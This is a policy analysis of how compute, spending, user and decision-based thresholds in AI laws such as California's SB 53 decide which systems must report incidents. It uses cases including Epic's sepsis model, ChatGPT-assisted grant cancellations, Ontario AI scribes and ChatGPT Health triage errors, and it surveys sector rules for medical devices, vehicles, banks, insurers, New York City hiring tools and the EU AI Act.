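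Bommasani and colleagues also worry that company-size tests could cover large, established firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. A test of AI research spending largely avoids this, because a supermarket chain's other costs would not count. Someone must still decide which salaries and chips count as AI research spending. That is easier than deciding which operations belong to a training run, because companies and tax authorities have long sorted expenses. However, the sample law's definition also depends on whether the research aims at broad, human-like abilities.

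California's SB 27 uses both spending and compute as triggers. Its main limits would apply to "very large frontier developers", according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A company would qualify if it had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

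Under this double test, a developer whose best model used as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 would be exempt regardless of its spending. A company that had trained a much larger model would also be exempt if it spent only $800 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that a mixed test could be a sensible intermediate step but warned that any test based partly on a model keeps some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

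Lifland and colleagues strongly support SB 27 and advised one of its co-sponsors, but they think companies could exploit its spending test. As they read it, the $1 billion threshold counts only spending on research on models above 10^25 operations. A company that spent $2.5 billion on AI research could therefore stay under the threshold by spending only $900 million of it on those larger models. They think better algorithms may soon make this easy, since a new model below 10^25 could outperform an older one above it. They also worry that large developers could leave some research to start-ups and later benefit from the results.

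### Users and consequential decisions

User numbers measure a model's potential impact by how many people a fault could reach. If 45 million people rely on a chatbot, a subtle error in its medical advice could do widespread harm even if the underlying model is small and scores low on tests of dangerous abilities. A compute or spending threshold might not cover the company that runs the chatbot.

Yet the people at risk are not always the users. Suppose a software company sells a loan-scoring tool to 40 banks, and each bank uses it on 50,000 applications a year. With 40 customers, the company is far below the 10,000 business users that count as high impact in Europe, so a count of users would miss it. A count of decisions would identify it, because its tool affects two million applications a year.

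Bommasani and colleagues account for this by including the type of use in their idea of impact. They mention decisions about employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice. Laws often call these "consequential decisions" because they affect a person's access to something important. The table applies each type of trigger to four hypothetical organisations.

| Organisation | Compute above 10^26? | AI research above $1 billion? | Dangerous test result? | 45 million users? | Consequential decisions? |
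|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with one very large, unreleased model | Yes | Yes | Unknown until tested | No | No |
| Developer of an efficient open model | No | No | Possible | Hard to count | No |
| Chatbot company using a small model | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Seller of loan-scoring software | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Impact thresholds cannot govern training, because there are no users to count at that stage. Heim and Koessler reject user numbers as a first filter for this reason, although they think a law could combine user numbers with compute to catch the most widely used models. The developer of an open model may also never learn who uses it. Banks and hospitals know more about their own use, but a law would have to require them or their suppliers to record it.

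Defining a consequential decision is also difficult. HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to produce risk plans and impact assessments whenever a system made a decision with a "material impact" on access to services or opportunities such as banking, healthcare or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise the bill, arguing that an employer who merely advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

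If a narrower law covered only software that makes the final decision, a bank might have an employee approve every score with one click and argue that the software only gives advice. A law that covered any software that scores or ranks applicants would close this gap without covering every job advertisement. It would still require a judgment about borderline tools, such as a model that summarises an application before an employee reads it.

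Someone other than the company also needs to check whether the law covers it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning. If organisations alone decide whether a law covers them, many may decide that it does not, and outsiders will struggle to tell an exempt organisation from one that is ignoring the law.

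## AI in regulated settings that the thresholds miss

By choosing compute and revenue as triggers, legislators avoided having to define a consequential decision. They also left out most of the organisations that make such decisions with AI. Under the California and New York laws, an organisation must report an incident only if three conditions hold together:

- the AI involved is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
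- the organisation itself trained that model;
- the event counts as a critical safety incident.

An AI system in everyday use can fall outside the reporting rules for any of three reasons. It may be too small or too specialised to meet the thresholds. It may run on a very large model that another company trained. Or the same company may train the model and run the service, but the law may not require it to report that kind of harm.

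Lawmakers chose to bind only model developers in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. Hospitals and banks may still have to report under older laws on medical devices or lending.

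### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released software that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each patient measurement by a weight and adds up the results.

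Such a formula needs almost no computing power. Suppose it has 100 weights and the developer trains it with 1,000 passes through the records of 500,000 patients. By the usual method of estimating computation for language models, training would take roughly 3 × 10^11 operations, which a laptop can perform in seconds. California's threshold is more than 300 trillion times higher. The law would not cover a tool that only predicts sepsis at any size, because it is not a foundation model.

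Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version before outside researchers had tested it widely. Several later studies, including one that Andrew Wong and others published in 2021, found that it performed poorly. These studies usually measure performance by the AUC, the chance that the software gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. One possible reason for the poor results is that the software used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a high score may add little to what the doctor already knows.

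Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems on 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of which involved sepsis. At each site they chose the cutoff score that would catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases, then counted the false alarms.

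| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Score needed to catch 60 percent of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The second version performed better than the first at every site. The first had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7 to 14 percent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But the second version still raises many false alarms. Among 10,000 visits like those in Michigan, about 410 would involve sepsis. It would flag about 1,900 patients, of whom 246 would have sepsis, and miss the other 164 sepsis cases.

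The right cut-off also varied widely. A hospital that copied Emory's cut-off of 37 might miss many patients whom a cut-off of 14 would catch. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to test the software on its own patients. They say many health systems do not do this with such tools.

The study measured the accuracy of predictions and did not trace any death to the software. Doctors and nurses also watch for sepsis, so they may diagnose cases the software misses. The results may also slightly overstate the software's accuracy. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, who made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

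According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, seven years after its release. A regulator would not have learned from frontier reporting about the weak results or the hospitals that kept the older software.

### Organisations that use another company's model

The clearest recent example of harm from using someone else's model comes from a court ruling on public grants. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, an American federal agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers and others. The grants were worth over $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting body, had chosen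 which grants to end.

SDNY Blog's *“The Devil Made Me Do It” Defense Rejected* reports that the officials gave ChatGPT brief descriptions of the grants and asked it to say whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to explain its answer briefly. Judge Colleen McMahon found that nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the explanations made sense. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

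A court made these findings in ruling for the plaintiffs without a trial, and the lead officials had admitted under oath to using ChatGPT. The ruling does not show that the model malfunctioned. ChatGPT may have answered the question it was given, and the main faults were the question and the lack of review. A report about the model from its developer, OpenAI, would have revealed neither fault.

The case is an imperfect example of a covered model in an uncovered organisation. SB 53 took effect only in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, one of OpenAI's largest models in early 2025, was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But even if the officials had used a larger model, a frontier law would not have required them to report how they used it, because they had not trained a model themselves.

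Companies that build products on existing models are in the same position. In Ontario, Canada, the provincial purchasing agency approved 20 suppliers of "AI scribes", which turn recorded consultations into medical notes. During the selection, each supplier's system processed the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the notes. Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports what they found:

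- 12 of the 20 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed;
- nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses;
- 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

The agency approved all 20 anyway. Accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, and having a presence in Ontario counted for 159. Approval required 371 points but no minimum score for accuracy, so a supplier could have scored zero on accuracy and still been approved. Suppliers also produced the notes on their own premises, which would have allowed them to run a recording several times and submit the best result.

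The tests used recordings of actors rather than patients, and two recordings are too few to estimate how often a system errs in a clinic. Will Falk, a health consultant, objected that the systems tested were old and that newer ones are better, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). This is plausible, since the tests took place before the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025. Doctors are also supposed to check the notes, but the systems were not required to make them confirm that they had done so.

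SB 53 does not apply to a purchasing decision in Ontario, but an American clinic could buy the same kind of product. The clinic's supplier, like the software firm in the first section's example, would normally have no duties under SB 53.

A very large organisation can be outside the frontier laws for the same reason. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a national health service whose staff use general-purpose AI chat tools in clinical care and to write records. The department's inspector general published *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) after a warning in January that this use posed a risk to patient safety. The inspector general did not identify a particular injury. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the department had not classified the tools as "high-impact",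 a federal label that would have required extra safeguards. The department accepted a recommendation to evaluate the tools as high-impact.

### A health chatbot from a covered developer

Sometimes the developer of a very large model also provides the service people use. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give people health guidance, including advice on how urgently to see a doctor. OpenAI is a frontier developer and offers the service directly to patients, without a hospital or another software firm as an intermediary, so whether it must report a mistake depends on the kind of harm.

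In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the service with 60 written cases. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood test results. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms, which gave 16 variants of each case and 960 responses. Three doctors had independently decided how urgent each case was.

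The worst errors came in cases that needed emergency treatment, where ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department in 33 of 64 responses (52 percent). It also recommended an unnecessary medical appointment in 83 of 128 responses about patients who could safely stay at home.

The 52 percent figure comes from 64 responses about only two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. It made no such error in 128 responses in an additional test of four classic emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction. Combining both tests would lower the error rate to 17 percent. Neither percentage is a good estimate for real emergencies, because the researchers did not choose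 the conditions by how often they occur.

The service also displayed its crisis-line banner inconsistently. For one patient who reported suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal test results. In a wider set of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four.

The study used written cases and made the service choose one of four levels of urgency. In a normal conversation, the service might have given a more qualified answer or asked another question. Real users may also describe their symptoms less clearly. OpenAI may have corrected some of these faults since the test. The study documents a dangerous error in a product that has reached millions of people, but it does not record an injury.

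Suppose a man with a severe asthma attack follows the advice to wait and dies at home. SB 53 would probably not require OpenAI to report his death. On an ordinary reading, his death, like the refused mortgage, is not a critical safety incident, and one death is far below the 50-casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk.

If the same error killed 60 people in different cities over a year, lawyers might argue about whether the shared fault made these deaths one incident. Either way, the definition doesn't cover bad medical advice. The EU's broader definition could cover even a single death, if OpenAI learned of it.

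### The figures for hospitals, medical devices and government

Hospitals provide some of the best data on AI in regulated settings. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed 2025 survey responses from 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. They found that 81 percent used some form of AI. The share using generative AI rose from 32 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025. About two-thirds used predictive AI, such as sepsis scores.

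Hospitals most often used AI to draft notes from consultations (73 percent of hospitals) and to predict the risks facing inpatients (70 percent). More than half also used it for scheduling, for billing and to help interpret medical images. Hospitals that used AI had adopted an average of nine of the 16 uses in the survey.

These percentages imply about 370 predictive uses, 315 generative uses and 54 that could be either for every 100 hospitals. Roughly half of the reported uses are predictive and so unlikely to involve a foundation model. This share depends partly on how the survey divided the work, and it does not measure how often hospitals use each tool.

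Generative tools are more likely to run on a large model, but hospitals rarely buy them from the developer that trained the model. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85 percent used tools from outside suppliers, 61 percent used tools from the company that supplies their health records software, and 29 percent reported developing their own. Richwine and colleagues think the hospitals in this last group mostly adapted commercial models, for example by writing instructions for them, rather than training new ones.

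The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of medical devices that use AI. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Of these, 1,230 were for radiology, and none used generative AI. Almost all are therefore specialised tools that would fall outside the frontier laws.

FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* covers devices authorised for sale but doesn't show how many hospitals, if any, use each one. It also omits authorised devices for which the agency has not yet published a summary.

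More importantly, much of the software in hospitals does not legally count as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress excluded software for administration, patient records and general wellness. It also excluded some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. So the list may include a rarely used scanner but omit a billing tool used on every patient.

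Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Of these, only 1,818 had reached a pilot or full operation, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The others were at an earlier stage or no longer in use.

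Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a lower growth rate, 69 percent instead of 105 percent, because it starts from a higher total for 2024. Brookings attributes some of the growth to clearer instructions on what agencies should report. It counts 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support benefits and other services, and 166 at the Department of Veterans Affairs that support healthcare.

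The inventory also classifies AI by how it is used, which a compute threshold does not do. Agencies must label a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is the principal basis for certain important decisions or actions. They applied the label to 445 uses, 12 percent of the total. For these uses, they had to provide information on matters such as testing, monitoring and appeals, but some of it was missing for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation.

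The wording of the test affects which uses get the label. Under the Biden administration, the label also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Among the uses that Brookings could match between the two years, 32 lost their label after the change, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

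The number of federal uses is higher than 3,611. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies certify that they use certain common commercial products instead of listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. Brookings adds that the inventory does not account for AI deployed through DOGE. ChatGPT's role in ending the humanities grants would therefore be missing from the government's main public record of its own AI.

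### Is most deployed AI outside the thresholds?

No census counts AI systems across the economy, and the hospital survey, the device list and the federal inventory leave out private lenders, insurers and employers. The claim that frontier reporting misses most deployed AI is therefore an inference, and whether it is true depends on what one counts.

| What one counts | Available evidence | Does frontier reporting miss most of it? |
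|---|---|---|
| Organisations using AI | 1,827 hospitals in one survey use AI; 12 developers had trained a model above 10^25 operations by mid-2025 | Yes |
| Separate AI systems | 1,614 listed medical devices, none generative; about half of hospital uses are predictive | Very probably |
| Conversations with AI | A few large developers run chatbots with millions of users | Possibly not |
| Automated scores and decisions | One sepsis model scores patients every 15 minutes in hundreds of hospitals | Unknown |

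The claim is best supported when counting organisations. The hospitals in a single survey outnumber the developers on Epoch AI's list by about 150 to one, and most of those developers were still below California's threshold. Including banks, employers and public agencies could only widen the difference.

Counting systems is harder because many products can use the same model. If 500 companies build scribes on one frontier model, one could count a single covered model or 500 uncovered products. The second count is more useful to patients because each product may record drugs differently. Specialised tools such as the listed medical devices are outside the thresholds whichever way one counts.

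Counting conversations could give the opposite answer. A frontier developer may handle more exchanges in a day than a small software company does in a year. If most people use a few popular chatbots, most conversations with AI may involve a company that files reports. Even then, the model may not be covered, because a large developer can run its chatbot on a model below the threshold. When the model is covered, the developer publishes a report about the model, not about mistakes in particular conversations.

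AI also does work outside conversations. Epic's sepsis model recalculates each patient's score 96 times a day. If the 731 hospitals using the second version had an average of 150 patients each, the model would produce about 10.5 million scores a day. So a simple model can also operate on a huge scale, although most of its scores affect no one.

The best measure depends on the purpose of the law. To prevent AI from helping with biological weapons, a government needs to know about the few models that could do so, and thousands of sepsis models add nothing to that danger. To detect unfair refusals or wrong diagnoses, it should count decisions and give more weight to the serious ones, because one cancelled grant matters more than a thousand conversations about recipes. The number of organisations is most useful for estimating the cost of a reporting duty, since each would have to collect and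 file information.

### What developers must tell the firms that use their models

An organisation that the thresholds don't cover may still receive information from a company that they do. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give firms that build it into their products enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations.

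The act requires these documents to include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can be part of, the rules on acceptable use, its basic design and number of parameters, and the type and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. The provider must also explain how to integrate the model and describe the type and origin of its training data. This helps a software firm build a product, but the list does not include an error rate for medical notes, so the firm has to measure that itself. Providers of openly released models do not have to supply these documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

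The documents go only to the firm that builds the product, so a hospital that buys the finished scribe has to rely on what that firm passes on.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to make a firm a model provider under the European Commission's one-third rule. If the supplier of a scribe fine-tuned the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section on a million consultations of 2,000 tokens each, it would use about 4.8 × 10^21 operations. It would need 2,500 times as many to reach a third of the operations used to train the original model. If a firm did pass the limit, its duties as a model provider would cover only its modification, so it could add to the original documentation instead of replacing it.

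SB 53 gives developers no separate duty towards firms that build on their models. These firms have to rely on the public transparency report, which must list any general restrictions on use, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. A clinic would benefit from knowing about a restriction on medical use, but the law does not require the developer to test the model for medical use or to warn customers individually when it discovers a fault.

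Developers also need to hear about faults from hospitals, which usually see the mistakes first. SB 53 does not require a hospital or its software supplier to report these mistakes to the developer. Members of the public, presumably including hospital employees, can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the law's narrow definition of an incident still applies.

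It may also be hard to tell which company caused the mistake. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that catastrophic risk under SB 53 excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Ordinary errors also raise the question of whether the model contributed. If a scribe records the wrong drug, its speech recognition may have transcribed the doctor incorrectly, or the language model may have changed a correctly transcribed word. Locating the fault requires comparing three records that different organizations may hold: the supplier's audio, the developer's record of the text that reached its model, and the hospital's final note.

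Some organisations do not collect this information even for themselves. VA OIG (2026) reported in January that the veterans' health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The inspector general warned that without one, the service could not detect patterns in its chat tools' errors or use them to make the tools safer. The department has since agreed to add AI risks to its existing patient safety programmes.

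## What regulated sectors must already report

A hospital, carmaker, bank or employer that falls outside the frontier laws may still have to report under the rules of its own sector. Many of these rules are older than modern AI. They apply to a product or a decision, such as a scanner that injures someone or a refused loan, regardless of the model's size. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing authorities could address risks revealed by reports of harm, perhaps without new powers specific to AI, but an authority first has to find out that AI was involved.

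### Medical devices

The manufacturer of a medical device sold in the United States must report to the FDA when it learns that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the manufacturer has to act quickly to protect public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt no one.

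This is the standard form of adverse event reporting. "May have contributed" is enough to trigger a report, so a company cannot wait until it has proved the cause. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database, with patients' identities removed.

The reports are much less useful for studying AI. The standard form identifies the device and its maker and gives a code for the type of problem, but it has no required field for whether AI contributed. A researcher has to match the reports to the FDA's separate list of AI devices and then read the descriptions, because a report about an AI-assisted scanner may concern a broken cable. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the system was not good enough to assess their safety.

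Reporting is difficult partly because AI errors often show up only in statistics. Suppose a program that reads chest scans misses 4 percent of tumours at most hospitals but 12 percent at one hospital with an unusual scanner. Each missed tumour looks like a difficult case that the radiologist missed too, so nobody at the hospital sees a malfunction to report. To find the fault, someone would have to compare error rates across hospitals, which a system of individual reports does not require.

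Software that does not legally count as a device, such as a billing tool or a typical AI scribe, falls outside this duty altogether.

### Automated vehicles

Road safety reports do record automation. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, issued a standing order requiring more than 100 named carmakers, suppliers and fleet operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed while a person supervises.

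Because of the 30-second rule, a company does not have to decide whether its software was to blame. It also cannot leave out a crash because the system handed control back to the driver one second earlier.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone or sets off an airbag. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. For automated driving systems, they report minor crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000.

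The agency's first data release, in June 2022, covered about ten months. It listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving automated driving systems. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers hear of a crash only if a customer complains, so these counts don't show that Teslas were more dangerous. Nobody could calculate crash rates from the release either, because it didn't include the miles driven with each system.

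NHTSA publishes the individual reports, although companies can ask it to withhold some details as confidential. It has also penalised a company for an incomplete report. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports to the agency left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

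### Banks

American bank supervisors have long had guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced the main text, which dated from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains the change.

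The new guidance has almost the opposite scope to California's frontier law. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. That includes a credit-scoring formula, even one a laptop could train, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The guidance also leaves out generative AI and "agentic" AI, meaning systems that take actions on their own, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving".

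The agencies expect the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Even those banks are free to ignore it, because it states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". When the agencies issued the guidance, they withdrew older documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. They plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

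None of this requires a bank to file a report about AI. Supervisors instead ask about it during examinations, and had begun to do so routinely by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these conversations, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI, following a recent executive order.

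The framework mainly concerns the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system mainly by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, and less by its technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

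The OCC's framework is close to the opposite of a compute threshold, but it does not bind banks. It does not establish supervisory expectations for them, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks. Their umbrella group has recently published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

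Examination findings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often examiners find a faulty model or what happens next.

Banks must tell regulators about a serious data breach within 36 hours, according to Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, but the misread payslip from the earlier example is not a breach. The bank would have to give the applicant its main reasons for refusing her, and most mortgage lenders also report their refusals to the government each year. Those annual records can name an automated underwriting system, but only one developed by certain organisations that buy, insure or guarantee mortgages. A bank's own payslip reader would not appear, so the records would show a refusal for insufficient income, with no sign that a model had misread her income as half the true figure.

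### Insurance

Insurance is regulated mainly by the states. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI that each state can issue as its own. About half the states have done so. The bulletin tells insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI in pricing, claims and other decisions, and says regulators may ask for it during an investigation or examination. Like banks, insurers prepare documents and submit them when a regulator asks.

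Regulators have also developed a common questionnaire, which covers how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data those systems use. A regulator could use the answers to compare insurers, which is hard to do with separate examinations.

Colorado requires life insurers that use outside consumer data, or algorithms and predictive models based on such data, to report every year on how they comply with the state's rules against unfair discrimination. An insurer that uses none of these must have an officer attest to that, so the state can tell an insurer with nothing to report from one that has failed to report.

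### Hiring in New York City

New York City has no such attestation for employers. Its Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

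An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group to get an "impact ratio". If a tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. In federal discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning sign. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can still comply.

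The law applies even to very simple software, because it covers tools based on statistical modelling and data analytics as well as AI. But it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies to a firm that gives a program's score a weight of 40 percent and divides the rest equally between an interview and experience. Another firm using the same program needs no audit if it gives the score 30 percent and the interview 40 percent.

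*Null Compliance* (2024) examined the law's results in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the findings and asking employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, with 11 employers having both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

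The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs did not count. The compliance rate could be anywhere from under 5 percent, if all 391 employers needed to publish an audit, to 100 percent, if only the 18 that published one needed to. Outsiders cannot tell where in that range it falls, a condition the study calls "null compliance".

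Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Their difficulty finding the documents is still informative, since an ordinary applicant is unlikely to search dozens of pages for a bias audit.

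Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination. A large lawsuit may cost more than the maximum city fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

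In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

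DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though a single company could account for several. DCWP knew about the 32 companies because they had published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published none.

*Null Compliance* attributes the weak enforcement partly to the law, which it says gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. DCWP's response supports the Comptroller, since it cited limited resources. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to study why it received so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and so has an interest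 in stronger enforcement, though their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert to the law firm's clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. A better-funded agency can check more employers, but unless the definition changes, an employer can still avoid the audit by giving the interview slightly more weight than the software.

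### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" based on its purpose. The category includes systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, access to public benefits, and policing. It also includes AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices and machines. Size is not a criterion, so the category can include a small statistical model and exclude a very large one used to write advertisements.

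For most of the listed uses, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Public authorities that use such a system must register too. The public can search most entries, but those on policing and migration are in a restricted section.

Under the AI Act, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority where it happened. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer, such as a hospital or bank, that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authority. California's law does not require this of deployers. For medical devices, which already have their own safety reporting system, the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

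None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet, so nobody can yet say how well the system works. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For at least another year, the AI Act will require incident reporting for the largest general-purpose models but not for software that screens job applicants.

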